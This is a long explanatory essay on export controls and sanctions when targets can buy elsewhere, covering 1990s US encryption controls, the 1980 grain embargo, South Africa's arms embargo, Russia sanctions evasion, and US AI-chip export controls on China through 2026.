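The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 discourages unilateral controls on items widely available abroad, which the 1979 Act had forbidden unless the president made an exception. Under the new Act's statement of policy (U.S. Code, 2018), such controls "generally are less effective", and the government should limit them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. This wording is vaguer but in one way more realistic, because "less effective" allows for controls that foreign suppliers only partly offset. Commerce must still have a process for assessing foreign equivalents and some way of dealing with them, but the Act leaves the details to officials.

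*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the Act's separate provision for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. When choosing which ones to control, officials must consider how far other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. To judge the last factor, they must forecast what would happen under the restriction.

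The Act does not set the weight of each factor. One official might conclude from a foreign research program that a control is pointless, while another might conclude that the US urgently needs to withhold help while the program still needs it. The State Department must also propose these technologies for joint control. If other governments have not adopted the control within three years, US officials can reconsider whether to continue alone.

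### Is the procedure any good?

Exporters who claim foreign availability stand to profit if the claim is accepted. The 1979 Act required Commerce to accept an applicant's written statements if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, an IATP-hosted critique of the system, argues that refusing a license "merely denies the business to U.S. producers", but one would expect exporters to say this whether or not it is true. Still, exporters know their competitors' products well, and their claims also faced scrutiny from the Defense Department. As of 1987, the department had often disputed draft findings that a product was available abroad but had never opposed a finding that it was not.

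Evidence can be weak even when the process includes an opponent. GAO auditors examined Defense's objections in two cases and found the supporting evidence "generally inconclusive" because it came mainly from the department's own engineers and from consultants. Commerce also had trouble getting evidence, since the foreign manufacturers and Soviet buyers who knew most about Soviet purchases had little reason to help. Commerce replied that it never had complete information and that no formula could suit every technology. The auditors concluded that it had probably used the best evidence realistically available, though they did not judge whether its findings were correct. The factory visits in the etching case provided better evidence than brochures.

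Assessments were also slow. The nine that Commerce had completed by July 1987 took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. Commerce blamed slow replies from companies and embassies, and said it needed time to consider Defense's arguments. After Congress set firmer deadlines, BIS completed the etching case in about five months. Defense had warned that such deadlines could release strategic goods from control without a thorough analysis. But delay can also distort the analysis, because a product that had no foreign equivalent when the exporter filed the claim may have several by the time officials decide.

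Company officials told the auditors that industry would not use the program unless it led to decontrol. So few assessments have been done in recent decades that the lack of a finding for a product is little evidence that it has no foreign equivalent.

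## Did US export controls create the foreign encryption industry?

For most of the 1990s, the procedure for claiming foreign availability did not cover strong encryption, because the US government classed it as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American software companies argued to Congress instead that export limits were useless because foreign firms sold equally good products, and that the limits were helping those firms grow. The controls did give some foreign companies an opening and push some American work abroad, but much of the foreign industry would probably have grown without them. Foreign products existed, but most people did not use them, so the controls had more effect than the companies admitted.

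### From munition to retail product

For decades after the Second World War, governments and their armed forces were almost the only buyers of cryptographic equipment, and the United States controlled it like other military goods. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), an exporter needed a separate license naming the customer, and officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of the public-key methods that protect internet commerce, and Susan Landau worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and wanted looser controls.

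The National Research Council (1996) concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption and influence what companies developed. They did not expect to hold it back forever. Congress had asked the council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy, and thirteen of the sixteen committee members held security clearances.

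In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with industry to make it easier to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. At the time, a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. By January 1997 someone had cracked one in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), a history of the debate written for Congress.

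The government loosened the limits in stages. From December 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let companies sell much stronger ones to banks, insurers and some other industries abroad. But that year a privacy group broke a 56-bit key with a machine that cost less than $250,000, and customers by then expected 128 bits. The rules of January 2000 largely removed the limits on key length and let companies export retail products of any strength after a single government review.

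Industry lobbied hard against the controls throughout. Jim Bidzos, who had run the encryption company RSA Data Security for 13 years, testified in June 1999 that foreign customers who could not get an American product bought a foreign one. He said the controls' only impact was "widespread deployment of foreign designed and manufactured software and hardware". His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), the record of a hearing on a bill to relax the controls. If Bidzos was right, the replacement share was 1.

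### Counting foreign products

The best-known evidence for the industry's case came out on the day of that hearing. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. A survey in December 1997 had found 656 from 29 countries, so the total had risen by almost a quarter in about 17 months. Britain led with 139 products, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms the team classed as strong, such as Triple DES, which applies the 56-bit American standard three times.

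The team, from George Washington University and a security company's research laboratory, posted requests for information on mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides. It found most of the new products by searching the web. An industry lobby group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the work.

There is little reason to doubt that hundreds of foreign products existed, but the reported growth rate is less reliable. The team found 149 new products in three weeks, and the total rose by 149, so apparently no product left the list in 17 months. Some of the growth may also reflect better searching. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the team found one company, founded in 1996, that made five products.

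Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average, based on those the laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years. The National Research Council had examined the same laboratory's earlier material and was less impressed. By 1996 the laboratory had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the 800-odd American and foreign products for which it had brochures. From the foreign brochures and manuals alone, the council found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one that accepted no key at all and came with a "super-password" from the vendor. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. Foreign and American products may well have been equally good on average, but that did not make either group secure.

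The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own market study in January 1996. It found that American software still dominated world markets, and it found no general-purpose software, such as word processors or operating systems, with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer. The NSA had an obvious interest in this result, and far fewer companies answered the study's questions than its organizers had expected. But the study also reported, awkwardly for the government, that buyers in many countries thought poorly of the encryption in exportable American products, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving it.

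The two surveys are compatible because foreign firms could sell hundreds of specialized security products while almost nobody outside the United States built encryption into a popular word processor.

### Would the foreign firms have grown anyway?

None of these counts shows what foreign firms would have sold if American companies had been free to export. Demand for secure email and online payments was growing with the internet. The number of computers connected to it rose more than sevenfold, from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million four years later. Over roughly the same period, the number of known foreign encryption products less than doubled, from about 450 to 805. Product counts don't measure sales, but export controls are hardly needed to explain growth on this scale.

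Foreign firms also had the necessary knowledge. Cryptographers had been publishing their main methods since the 1970s, and IDEA, a strong cipher, came from Switzerland in the early 1990s. When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad. Hoffman and colleagues themselves wrote that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away from the United States".

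Sales inside the United States are a rough test of whether foreign firms needed the controls to succeed. American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, and buyers of specialized security products could easily get it, so the controls did not protect foreign firms there. Some still did very well. Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls, earned 45 percent of its revenue in the United States in early 1999. Data Fellows of Finland listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. The controls may have helped such companies finance their American business by making sales elsewhere easier, but the companies could clearly compete without that help.

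Other foreign products do look like induced supply. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold a program called WebSecure to people whose exported American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. It passed their web traffic through software that used 128 bits. Without the 40-bit limit, Baltimore would have had little reason to make it.

The German company Brokat is the strongest example. A subcommittee that advised the US government on encryption exports reported in 1998 that Brokat had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls may have cost American companies sales of much more than encryption. But Brokat's encryption worked alongside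 American browsers, which bank customers continued to use.

The subcommittee also reported that the controls were driving American companies into partnerships with foreign encryption suppliers, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms had all benefited. Some American companies bought foreign teams and kept them abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. The American company Network Associates could not export its email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). According to the Congressional Research Service, Network Associates arranged in 1998 for a Swiss company to rebuild the program from a printed book, which was legal to send abroad.

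This is better evidence of cause than the product counts, because the companies were responding to the controls. Even William Reinsch, the Commerce official who ran the controls and defended them, warned that companies would probably move all their encryption work abroad if Congress let Americans develop it freely there. But nobody seems to have measured how much work moved, and some of the foreign supply was American in origin, such as the Swiss version of PGP, which was a copy of an American program.

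Foreign firms used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised no "political" limits on the length of its keys. JCP, a British company, called exported American tools "crippled". In India, a defense research agency warned in January 1999 that American exports were too weak to rely on, and another agency replied that it might make the country's financial institutions buy Indian security software. Such a rule would have created a protected market for Indian firms. The advertisements are weaker evidence, because a company will mention a rival's handicap whether or not that handicap is the reason the company exists.

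The National Research Council thought it impossible to predict whether the controls would create serious foreign competitors, but it saw reason for concern. An earlier study had found that strong foreign competition appeared in several high-technology industries around the time the United States began enforcing strict controls on them. The council accepted that this did not prove the controls had caused the competition. It added that new rivals could appear more easily in software, which requires less capital than manufacturing, and that a single country with weak controls would be enough to produce a rival.

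So the controls helped particular firms, but the surveys cannot show how much of the foreign industry exists because of the controls. A better study would have compared encryption with security products that American companies could export freely, such as software that only checks a user's identity. If foreign firms had grown much faster in encryption than in those products, the controls would be a likely reason.

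### A product exists, but do people use it?

The case for the controls did not depend on a lack of foreign products. At the 1999 hearing, Senator John Ashcroft pointed out that terrorists could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany and use it to send messages to and from the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch agreed and said the policy had never been meant to prevent this. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that the government could find a way to deal with an individual who used strong encryption, but was more worried about encryption becoming "ubiquitous".

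Diffie and Landau explain why the difference matters. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether each message is worth recording. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but if many do, even weakly, the equipment records far too much and analysts cannot pick out what they want. An agency that monitors whole networks therefore loses little when a few careful people buy a Finnish program, but a great deal when every browser encrypts automatically.

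The controls had their greatest effect on automatic encryption. Most people never add a security program to their computer and use whatever came with it. Netscape limited the encryption in the downloadable version of its browser to what it could easily export, because foreigners could download it. The version sold in shops had much stronger encryption, but most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many not to bother.

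Companies made these choices because they sold about half their products abroad and did not want to support two versions. Foreign firms could not easily fill the gap, since a customer who wanted stronger encryption in Windows had no foreign version to buy. The council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, called them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption both abroad and at home.

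Neither source measured the delay. The council noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, so lack of interest might explain much of the low use abroad. But the controls had weakened American mass-market software too, which makes the comparison less reliable. The council thought the controls and lack of interest probably both contributed. It also accepted that major powers made their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable, and that the controls could not affect those.

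The availability argument was largely sound for a determined buyer, but it failed for the much larger number of people who would have used strong encryption only if it had come with their software. Reinsch said in 1999 that 128-bit products were available and would soon be widely available, but that far fewer people used them than their existence implied. The survey of 805 products had no data on use.

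### Looking a year ahead

The PROTECT Act, the bill before the Senate committee, would have made foreign availability decisive. It would have immediately allowed the export of products with keys of up to 64 bits. Companies could have exported a stronger product if a comparable foreign one was generally available or would be within twelve months. An advisory board with an industry majority would have judged whether a product met this test. The Commerce Secretary could have rejected the board's findings, subject to court review, and the president could have overridden them.

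The twelve-month forecast improved on the older legal test for a whole category of goods, which considered only current supply. But McNamara objected that policy would be based on "unfounded market trends", and the fast-changing software market was hard to predict.

A more serious problem was the meaning of "comparable". The Justice Department complained that a foreign product with the same key length could end controls on an American one even if the foreign product was hard to use, too expensive, rarely used or intended for something else. An obscure Estonian program could then have allowed the export of strong encryption in an American browser with millions of users. Reinsch added that the United States had a monopoly on very few technologies, so a rule based only on foreign availability would also end controls on machine tools and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

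The committee approved the bill that June, but it went no further. A similar bill passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and then in September the government announced that it would relax the rules itself.

Foreign competition was only one reason for the change. Diffie and Landau put more weight on the internet, which had made encryption essential to business, and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. If an American open-source operating system went abroad without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The government also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software for its own use, and that software needed strong encryption.

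Other governments' export rules mattered too. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to close a loophole that had let countries export mass-market encryption of any strength. This could have been an effective joint restriction, but each member applied the rules at its own discretion. Reports then spread in Europe that an American-led surveillance network called Echelon was spying on European companies, and governments there became keener on encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on exports among its members and to close trading partners. The United States dropped its license requirement for most of the same countries the following month.

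### A foreign source that was not equivalent

American intelligence could still spy on some buyers who avoided American encryption. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which could not make their own and presumably trusted a supplier from a neutral country. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages, as The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

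Crypto AG shows that a brochure and satisfied customers cannot establish that two security products are equivalent. The company was outside the United States, had plenty of machines to sell, and already had governments using them, so it appeared to be a clear example of foreign availability. But the machines did not keep secrets from the agencies whose access the American controls were protecting. The 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA observed that customers could not tell how strong a product's encryption was, and for decades many governments could not tell either. This one case does not suggest that firms like Brokat sold rigged products.

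### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls also left behind a security problem. To qualify for easy export, software generally had to use public keys of no more than 512 bits when two computers set up a shared secret key. Many programs still supported these export-grade keys long after 2000, partly to stay compatible with older software. In 2015 researchers described two attacks that exploited this support, called FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could tamper with a connection made the browser and the website use an export-grade key, broke the key, and read the traffic. The attacks worked on then-current browsers, including those of Americans, whom the export limits had never formally covered.

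## What do sanctions achieve when the target can buy elsewhere?

Sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that governments impose to punish or weaken another country. Most of the goods they cover have to be grown or manufactured, shipped and paid for, whereas anyone can copy an encryption program. A target that can buy elsewhere usually still gets the goods, but it may get fewer of them, pay more, wait longer or settle for worse ones. How much that matters depends on what it needs them for.

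### Seventeen million tons of grain

In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by cutting off most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The Soviet harvest had been very poor, and American officials had offered to sell 25 million tons in the year to September 1980. Carter let through the 8 million tons that an earlier agreement guaranteed and withheld the other 17 million.

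The CIA's *USSR* (1981), a secret assessment since declassified, compares Soviet grain imports with the agency's forecast from before Carter's embargo. The agency had expected imports of 36 million tons, 26 million of them American. The Soviet Union actually imported about 28 million, 8 million of them American. Other exporters sold it about 19 million tons instead of the expected 10 million, replacing roughly half of what Carter withheld. Argentina sold 6 million tons, twice the forecast, and Canada and Australia together sold 3.3 million more than forecast.

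The forecast is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the embargo, because Soviet buyers had already indicated they would take all the American grain on offer. It may be a little high, since Soviet ports would have had to work near capacity to unload so much.

American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union could replace 12 to 15 million tons of American grain if other exporters ignored the embargo, and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. It replaced about 9 million, although the cooperation was half-hearted. Argentina refused to limit its sales. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain, but they would cap their sales only at "traditional or historic levels". All the major exporters except Canada then shipped record amounts.

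Transport may explain the remaining gap better than diplomacy. Argentine ports were too shallow for the largest ships, so moving the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships, which crowded the Soviet ports. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union could have imported much more even if it had found more grain to buy.

The embargo was aimed at Soviet livestock production. The missing grain could have produced 650,000 tons of pork, about 4 percent of the country's annual meat output. Soviet farms drew on stored grain, and meat output fell by 3 percent, although the CIA had originally expected no fall that year. Soviet shoppers noticed the shortage, but Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

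The embargo was also losing its effect. By February 1981 the analysts expected Soviet imports to recover to 34 million tons that year even if the embargo continued. The United States had promised the other exporters that it would not expand into their usual markets, and Canada and Australia thought it had broken that promise by signing a grain agreement with China. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April.

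The longer-term effect on American farmers is harder to judge. FERN, a food and farming news service, reported four economists' finding that the US share of world grain trade declined over the next four decades. The economists argued in farmdoc daily (2018) that four American embargoes and suspensions in seven years probably had a larger effect together than separately. Some foreign grain may therefore be induced supply, grown because buyers no longer trusted the United States. But a decline over forty years has many possible causes, including the spread of farming in Brazil.

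### South Africa learns to make its own arms

The UN Security Council asked governments in 1963 to stop selling arms to South Africa and made the embargo mandatory in November 1977. South Africa turned increasingly to Armscor, a state arms company, and to private contractors at home. By the 1980s they were making rifles, ammunition, mine-resistant vehicles and the G5, a howitzer with an unusually long range. South Africa exported the G5 to Iraq while still under the embargo.

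The new industry still depended on foreign knowledge. The G5 was based on the work of Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who went to prison in the United States for illegally supplying South Africa. The army's standard rifle was a version of an Israeli one. A weapon's design can be copied, so South Africa needed to obtain each one only once.

South Africa had more trouble getting complex weapons. It built six simple nuclear bombs, but it could not build a modern jet fighter or a submarine. France canceled two submarines and two small warships it was building for the South African navy, and the navy acquired no other submarines while the embargo lasted. The air force rebuilt its old French Mirage fighters with Israeli help. In Angola in 1987 and 1988, South African pilots faced Soviet-made MiG-23s with better missiles and lost control of the air. South Africa began developing its own attack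 helicopter in the 1980s, but the air force did not receive the first one until the late 1990s, several years after the embargo ended.

It is hard to say how much of this industry would have existed without the mandatory embargo. Armscor dated from 1968, and some of its best-known vehicles were in production or development before 1977. The voluntary embargo had given the government a reason to prepare, and the war in Angola increased its need for weapons. Brazil, which faced no UN embargo, also became a significant arms exporter in the 1980s. The mandatory embargo probably sped up an existing effort, and it made the most advanced weapons much harder to get.

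### How much less did Russia import?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports to Russia of goods ranging from microchips to machine tools. China supplied 63 percent of Russia's imports of the targeted goods in 2023, up from 25 percent in 2021, according to *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025). Emlinger and Lefebvre reported separately that Russia's spending on imports with both civilian and military uses rose by 40 percent over those two years, to $52.9 billion.

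That increase does not show that the controls failed. A country at war needs more of these goods, and higher prices push up spending even if the quantity falls. To measure the effect of the controls, researchers have to estimate what Russia would have imported during the same war without them.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, estimated the effect of export bans on sales to Russia using Russian customs records and a hand-built list of which countries banned which products, and when. For example, they compared German ball bearings with ball bearings from countries that had not banned them, to allow for wartime demand, and with German goods that remained legal, to allow for German companies' general reluctance to deal with Russia. They left China, Turkey and other countries friendly to Russia out of the comparison countries in this first test because those countries'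 sales rose in response to the bans. In a second test, they looked at what happened around the date of each ban. Banned and unbanned goods had followed similar trends before the war, which makes the comparison more credible.

Imports of a product from the countries that had banned it fell by 55 percent relative to unbanned trade. Imports of the sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27 percent through 2023, so other routes made up about half of the loss. The test based on the dates of the bans showed a smaller overall fall of 18 percent.

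The bans also reduced revenue at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports, by about 14 percent relative to similar firms, and by about 18 percent in science and technology. Competitors did not make up the lost output. But Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of a narrow list of components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical to Russian weapons. Russia seems to have protected its supply of the parts its weapons makers needed most, while other firms went short.

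Researchers disagree about those critical goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of 50 types of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half. Yet Emlinger and Lefebvre found that suppliers outside the sanctioning countries had fully replaced the lost volume for 73 percent of strategic products by 2023. Both findings could be true if a few expensive products account for most of the missing value. The studies also used different data. Risinger and Hilgenstock relied on what other countries reported selling to Russia, and traders who fear sanctions have a reason to hide such sales. They made no claim about what caused the fall.

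### Rerouted goods and real substitutes

A chip that reaches Moscow from Hong Kong may come from a Chinese factory, or it may be an American chip that a trader resold. Rerouted Western goods are derived supply, and Western governments can reduce them by finding the traders and cutting them off. They would find it much harder to stop goods that China designs and makes itself.

Egorov and colleagues could tell the two apart because Russian customs forms list both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. Rerouting accounted for almost all of the increase in sanctioned products from friendly countries, and about two-thirds of the increase was goods made in countries that had imposed sanctions. Importers have good reason to lie about a product's origin, so the true share may be higher.

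In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) found that direct EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73 percent. Extra sales from countries friendly to Russia made up about half of the lost value in 2022 and nearly all of it in 2023. But Ito found little sign that these countries were reselling EU goods. When a country such as Kazakhstan imported 1 percent more of a sanctioned product from the EU, its exports of that product to Russia typically rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 percent.

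Egorov and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. Ito's international trade statistics do not distinguish a resold German part from one made in Turkey, as Ito acknowledges. The statistics also miss Western products that never pass through Europe, such as an American phone assembled in China. Ito's figures for replacement are in dollars, so they also reflect higher prices and wartime demand.

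Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, dealt with the phone problem by using trademarks to compare Western brands with brands from neutral countries, within the same product type and month. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, middlemen in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade in Western brands. Russian buyers replaced a further 23 to 40 percent by switching to brands from neutral countries. Egorov and colleagues found a smaller role for substitutes, partly because the two teams define a substitute differently.

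### Paying more for something worse

Russia's remaining suppliers raised their prices. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared what exporters charged Russia with what they charged other customers for the same type of product, before and after the invasion. Russia's import prices rose by 13 percent on average because of the war and the sanctions, and prices for strategic goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions rose by 122 percent. Higher shipping and insurance costs explained only part of the increase, and the two economists concluded that exporters were mostly taking larger profits.

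*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found a similar pattern. Prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold to other countries (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). For example, Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but got 13 percent fewer of them, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the same research.

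The size of the markup depends heavily on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for war-critical goods as China's other customers did. But for most of the war, Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price across all its suppliers. Russia had also paid China a premium before the invasion, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller orders. A rise in the average price per item can also reflect a switch to more expensive models, so some of it may not be a markup.

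Quality is harder to measure, and none of these researchers tested the goods. Before the invasion, Russia had paid 78 percent more on average for products from the countries that later imposed sanctions than for the same types of products from elsewhere. Emlinger and Lefebvre inferred from this that the new suppliers' goods were of lower quality. A shift to cheaper suppliers would also help explain why Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the average price per kilogram of sanctioned products, since it could offset increases in what individual suppliers charged. But cheaper products are not always worse, and a Chinese bearing may be adequate for a truck.

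Imports of sanctioned goods from friendly countries began to rise within a month or two of a ban, but middlemen's share of the trade in Western brands kept growing until mid-2023.

### Why do third countries step in?

The political scientist Bryan Early examined this question in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), using data on American sanctions from 1950 to 2002. He distinguished between governments that give a target aid for political reasons and countries whose companies trade with it for profit. The Soviet Union sustained Cuba with aid, while merchants in Dubai made money by supplying Iran. The countries that traded for profit were often American allies. They had the commercial connections, and their governments could expect the United States to hesitate before punishing them.

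The markups on sales to Russia fit the profit explanation. Each supplier that leaves the market makes staying more profitable for the others, so sanctions create part of the incentive to evade them. Governments outside the coalition typically did little to stop suspicious trade until the sanctioning countries pressured them, according to *A game of cat and mouse*, a report by the Polish research center OSW.

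Secondary sanctions try to deter foreign companies and banks from dealing with the target by penalizing those that do. Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year from Russian business and $1 billion from business that depends on access to dollars. If dealing with Russia carries more than a 2 percent chance of losing that access for a year, the bank is better off giving up its Russian clients. A small trading firm with no other customers has much less to lose, and its owner can register another if the authorities shut it down. Chupilkin and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of Russia's imports of Western brands after March 2022 came by routes they had not seen in earlier records.

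The evidence that secondary sanctions work is mixed. In December 2023 President Joe Biden authorized penalties on foreign banks that helped pay for supplies to Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China, although banks can obstruct trade by delaying payments without affecting the price. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* used a model of world trade and found that targeted secondary export bans reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. That result depends on how well the model represents traders' behavior.

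Oil is a more direct example. In October 2025 the United States added Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's largest oil producers, to its sanctions lists, and middlemen became reluctant to handle their oil. By March 2026 the effect was fading, and buyers in India were showing new interest (OSW, 2026).

Governments can also put pressure on a whole country. KSE Institute's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026) records that in 2026 the EU first used its power to restrict exports to a country that helps evade sanctions, against Kyrgyzstan. China is a much harder target because the EU and the United States depend on trade with it. Chinese exports of all goods to Russia grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

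### When do the extra costs matter?

A higher price matters little when the item is a small part of the cost of something the target badly wants. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $20,000 worth of foreign electronics. If the price of the electronics rises by 122 percent, the missile costs about 2.4 percent more. A government at war would keep building missiles at that price, but it would have to stop or redesign them if it could not get the parts at all.

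The same markup can ruin a civilian manufacturer that competes on price and spends half its budget on imported components. Sanctions can therefore considerably damage an economy while barely slowing its arms factories, at least at first. Even a large markup may not reduce imports. Machine tools, which shape metal parts for both weapons and civilian goods, were the only category of war-critical goods in which Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russian imports had risen, even though Russia was paying China about four times what other customers paid.

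Lower quality matters most when the target faces an opponent with better equipment, as South African pilots did over Angola. Delay matters when the target is short of time or the restricting country can use the delay to prepare. A smaller quantity matters when the target needs large amounts and has little in storage. The Soviet Union could absorb the loss of grain because it had reserves and could make do with less meat for a year.

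Skeptics argue that these costs rarely change a government's policy. An influential study counted sanctions as successful in 40 of 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reexamined those 40 and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in many of the others. Russia is still fighting after more than four years of sanctions, and it has earned over $1 trillion from fossil fuel exports since the invasion, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?*, a 2026 policy paper, attributes even Russia's recent economic slowdown to high interest rates rather than sanctions.

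Pape's count is biased toward stubborn targets because it leaves out governments that gave in to a threat before sanctions were imposed. Even so, the skeptics are probably right that extra costs alone seldom persuade a government to abandon a war it considers vital.

But the EU also had a more modest aim, to reduce Russia's ability to fight. Sanctions can serve that aim without changing the Russian government's mind, because a factory that cannot replace a broken machine produces less. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions have made the war more expensive for Russia and could do more, but that Ukraine's defense still depends on continued money and weapons from its allies.

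## Have chip export controls given China its own chips sooner?

Sanctions sent Russian buyers mainly to suppliers that already existed. With AI chips, the main alternative is China's own industry, and critics say that American controls are building it up. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has probably won many customers sooner because of the controls. But related controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how much Huawei can produce, so Chinese developers have less computing power than they could have bought from Nvidia.

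Nvidia argues that if American firms don't sell AI chips to China, Huawei will, and it will spend the proceeds on making better ones, so the controls would defeat themselves. In the April 2026 interview with Patel, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Some US officials have agreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting, and that it helped turn them against Nvidia's chips.

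Whether the controls really increase Chinese supply in this way depends on what else limits it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answered the argument when Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. It said Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand because the United States and its allies restrict the equipment for making them. It also said American sales would take little business from Huawei, because Beijing can guarantee the company customers by keeping American chips out.

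An AI chip combines a processor with memory, and the best ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly. Huawei designs its processors but relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make them. The controls cover HBM and the machines that print the finest circuits. Banning sales of finished chips removes Huawei's strongest competitor, but the bans on equipment and memory take away what Huawei needs to supply the customers it gains.

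### From October 2022 to December 2026

The United States began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended controls to all advanced AI chips going to China, and it tightened them a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in December 2024.

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

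Much the same happened with the far more powerful H200. President Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and from January 2026 officials reviewed applications one by one. That July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing started letting some in that August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

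Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

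Two days after Kress spoke, a new US rule took effect. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

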